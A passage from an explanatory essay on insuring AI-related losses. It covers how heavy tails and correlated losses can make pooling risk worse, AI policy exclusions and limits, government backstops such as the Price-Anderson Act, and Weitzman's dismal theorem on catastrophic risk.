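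World population is a hard limit on deaths, and the shadow-mean method uses it as the limit for pandemics. World wealth is a less exact limit on financial losses, because a catastrophe can also destroy future income. Both limits matter mainly because they keep the expected loss finite, since neither protects anybody.

### When does pooling make things worse?

Insurance normally works because the average of many losses is steadier than a single loss. If the losses are independent and uncapped, with a tail index below 1, the average is less steady than a single loss, as in the earlier example of a bank with two risks. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the average of 100 losses has a scale about $100^{1/\alpha - 1} \approx 3.2$ times that of a single loss. An insurer that pools 100 such losses therefore needs roughly three times as much capital per policy to be as safe as an insurer with one policy.

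The next table compares this with losses censored at 10,000 times the minimum. The first three columns give the pool size and the average loss that one pool in a hundred exceeds. The last column gives the width of the range containing the middle half of outcomes. All amounts are approximate multiples of the minimum loss.

| Losses in the pool | 1-in-100 average, no cap | 1-in-100 average, with cap | Middle half of averages, with cap |
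|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 316 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 580 | 580 | 11 |
| 100 | 1,030 | 140 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 1,840 | 56 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3,270 | 36 | 4.4 |

The crossover number for this cap, about 1,600, gives only the order of magnitude of the pool size at which pooling starts to help, because the turning point depends on which risk the insurer worries about. For a 1-in-100 year, pooling increases the risk until the pool has about 16 losses, the size at which a 1-in-100 total first reaches the cap. A pool of a little over 30 losses is safer than a single loss by this measure. Ordinary variation keeps growing until the pool has a few hundred losses, and it doesn't return to its level for a single loss until the pool has around 10,000.

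An insurer can therefore be unable to get past the turning point. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) models a market in which insurers offer no catastrophe cover and don't join a reinsurance market, even though the market as a whole has enough capacity to share the risk fully. This can happen when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, meaning their owners can lose no more than they put in.

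Suppose, using the figures above, that 20 insurers can each carry five of the capped losses. On its own, each faces a 1-in-100 average of about 480. The figure rises to about 580 if two pool their losses and about 640 if three do, but falls to about 140 if all 20 join. Every insurer would gain from the full pool, but no two would gain by starting it. Ibragimov and colleagues see a possible role for a central agency in coordinating the insurers.

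There are other explanations for thin catastrophe markets besides their model. *The market for catastrophe risk* examined insurance against hurricanes and earthquakes. Most insurers bought relatively little reinsurance against the largest events, where protection is in theory most valuable, and paid premiums that were high compared with expected losses. Of eight possible explanations, the paper found restrictions on the supply of capital the most convincing. Such restrictions can keep a market from sharing its largest risks even if pooling them would work mathematically.

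### Correlated losses

The table assumes independent losses. If every pair of losses has correlation $\rho$ and each loss has standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right).$$

The first term shrinks as the pool grows, but the whole expression never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. A cap keeps $\sigma$ finite but does not change $\rho$. In the capped example, $\sigma$ is about 323, so the average of 10,000 independent losses has a standard deviation of 3.2. With a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation is 72, well above the expected loss of 27.5. Pooling these 10,000 policies reduces the variance no more than pooling 20 independent ones would, and adding more policies would not change that.

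A fault in a widely used AI model could easily produce a correlation at least that large. An insurer with thousands of small customers might look well diversified but still have most of its risk in two or three model providers.

Correlated claims can also affect demand for insurance. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) models an insurer that has to pay many clients at once, which strains its cash. Customers who know this may buy more insurance when the price rises, at least while prices are low. This makes sense if an insurer selling cheap policies couldn't pay everybody. The paper shows that such a market can fail and that the failure is a stable equilibrium, so the market may not recover by itself.

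### What do AI policies cover?

According to Trout and colleagues, standalone AI policies currently have limits of up to $50 million and cover losses such as invented answers, data leaks, copyright infringement and reputational damage. Other insurers add AI cover to an existing policy, often with a sub-limit, a lower limit for one kind of loss. Trout and colleagues think that the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times today's limits, and that coverage in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

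These limits understate what insurers might have to pay. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from cyber, professional liability and other policies that don't mention AI. An insurer could have to pay up to the full limit of such a policy for an agent's mistake, even though it never charged for that risk.

Insurers are closing this gap by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, filed optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, effective from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. Regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. The standard exclusion applies to any machine-learning system that can create content, including both programs that draft emails and agents that move money.

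An exclusion works like a policy limit of zero. The harm still occurs, and the company or its victims pay for it. Exclusions may reduce harm indirectly, since a company that bears its own losses has more reason to avoid them. But without coverage, the company also has no insurer checking its safeguards.

A narrower exclusion applies only to failures of the upstream model provider. It removes the most correlated losses, so the insurer can pool the rest much more easily. Customers keep the correlated losses, which none of them can diversify or control. Trout and colleagues recommend this exclusion for now but warn that it will be difficult to apply. Without detailed logs, it may be impossible to tell whether a loss came from the model or from the way the customer set it up.

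The policy's wording also determines what counts as one event. Billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. For AI, the question might be whether a hundred wrong answers caused by the same bad dataset are a hundred events or one. If each answer causes a $1 million loss and the policy pays up to $10 million per event with no overall limit, the insurer owes $100 million if the answers are separate events and $10 million if they are one.

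Heavy tails help explain why insurers keep limits low. The expected cost of doubling a limit depends on the tail index $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, cover from $50 million to $100 million has an expected cost 29% lower than cover from $25 million to $50 million. With $\alpha = 0.8$, its expected cost is 15% higher, and the next doubling adds another 15%. An insurer that doesn't know the tail index therefore can't tell whether each doubling should cost more or less than the one before.

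### Who pays above $50 billion?

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes that cause losses below about $50 billion, such as a failure at a major supplier. They compare this to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty security update cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. They expect virtually no private cover for catastrophes with larger losses, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism or loss of control over an AI system. They put American losses at roughly $150 billion from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and $20 trillion from COVID-19, both in 2026 dollars.

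The $50 billion figure is a judgement about how much capital the market could supply, so the commercial interest mentioned earlier is relevant. The lead author's company, and the insurers and brokers that employ other authors, would benefit from wider demand for AI insurance and from a government guarantee that limited insurers' losses. Private capacity has a limit even if this estimate of it is wrong.

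How much this leaves uninsured depends on how heavy the tail is. Suppose AI catastrophes start at $1 billion and can't exceed $100 trillion, and insurers pay the first $50 billion of each one. The part above $50 billion is then 9% of the expected harm when the tail exponent $\alpha$ is 1.5, 46% when it is 1.1 and 85% when it is 0.8. At $\alpha = 0.8$, insurers would pay in full for nearly all the incidents but cover only 15% of the expected harm.

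Trout and colleagues discuss several ways to cover the rest, including a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers and modelled on one in the nuclear industry. It would be weak at spreading losses, because a pool of about five members is in the range where pooling heavy-tailed losses makes a 1-in-100 year worse, and because its members would run similar technology. The stronger case for a mutual is that developers who pay for each other's accidents have good reason to inspect each other, which could reduce the harm.

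Catastrophe bonds are another option. Investors put up the full amount in advance and lose it if the catastrophe happens, so there is no doubt about payment. But this makes the bonds expensive, and they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

The third is a government backstop like the Price-Anderson Act, which governs American nuclear power. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident's costs, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government is responsible for a layer above that. Trout and colleagues note that the scheme has earned the government modest net revenue. For a heavy-tailed risk, this is weak evidence that the guarantee is cheap, because the record probably lacks the largest accidents.

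A government backstop moves the excess losses to taxpayers, who would probably have paid for much of them anyway. Promising this in advance at least lets the government demand safety measures in return. But a free backstop can weaken incentives, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy, has done so.

Insurance limits can also increase the total harm. Trout and colleagues attribute only $14 billion of the $150 billion lost through the September 11 attacks to loss of life and $42 billion to property. They attribute most of the rest to fear, and some to insurers who suddenly stopped covering terrorism, which left airlines and builders unable to meet the insurance requirements in their loans. In their worst case, an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could similarly cost several trillion dollars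 over five years, though that estimate relies on cyber scenarios and is quite speculative.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe has no insurance policy limit to cap the losses it must consider. Economists have debated this problem at length for climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) presents a "dismal theorem," in which the expected harm from a catastrophe grows without limit as the assumed worst case gets worse.

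The argument concerns welfare, so it can apply even though nobody can lose more money than there is. Let $C$ be future consumption as a fraction of today's, and write $C = e^{-Z}$, so that a large $Z$ means a severe collapse. Economists often assume that the value of an extra unit of consumption is $C^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. With $\eta = 2$, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost 90% of its consumption. Leaving aside any discount for time, the amount worth giving up today for one more unit in the future, whatever happens, is

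$$E[C^{-\eta}] = E[e^{\eta Z}].$$

If $Z$ is normally distributed with a known standard deviation, this expectation is finite. But people have to estimate the standard deviation from limited data. Weitzman shows that uncertainty about such parameters fattens the tail of the forecast, even after Bayesian updating on everything observed. In the simplest version, the normal distribution becomes a Student's t, which has a power-law tail. The expectation is then infinite for every positive $\eta$, because $e^{\eta Z}$ grows faster than any power law shrinks. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost anything today to secure a little more consumption after a collapse.

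A floor under consumption makes the expectation finite, but its value then depends on the floor. Suppose that $\eta = 2$ and that $Z$ has a tail index of 3. Lowering the floor from 1% of today's consumption to 0.1% makes an extra unit of consumption at the floor worth 100 times as much, while the chance of reaching the floor falls only by a factor of 3.4. These worst cases therefore contribute about 30 times as much to the expectation. No data can show which floor is right, because nobody has observed either.

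Nordhaus (2010) accepts that standard cost-benefit analysis fails under Weitzman's assumptions, but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on risk aversion. The expectation is finite if the chance of a collapse falls fast enough as $Z$ grows, or if an extra unit of consumption has some maximum value however poor people are. Weitzman's assumption that this value has no maximum is the more doubtful part of his case. The formula $C^{-\eta}$ may describe choices between ordinary incomes quite well, but applying it to the near-extinction of a society is an extrapolation.

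In *Bounded uncertainty and climate change economics* (2010), Christopher Costello and co-authors objected to a different assumption, that the temperature rise has no upper limit. If the rise has a finite limit and consumption stays above zero at the worst temperature, the infinite result disappears.

Both replies deal well with the infinite result, but Weitzman had a broader concern. He answered early criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and in Weitzman (2011) he writes that he is far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. A finite answer that changes 30-fold depending on a floor no one can observe isn't much more useful to a government than an infinite one.

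The harm from an AI incident is bounded, so its expected value is finite, but that value can still depend strongly on the assumed bound if the tail is heavy enough. For monetary losses, this means a tail index of about 1 or less. In the example with catastrophes from $1 billion upwards, suppose the government pays everything above $50 billion. At $\alpha = 0.8$, raising the assumed maximum from $10 trillion to $100 trillion raises the government's expected cost per catastrophe from about $21 billion to $39 billion. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the same change raises it by only about 5%, from $263 million to $277 million. The insurers' expected cost doesn't change at either value of $\alpha$ because their contracts already cap their losses.
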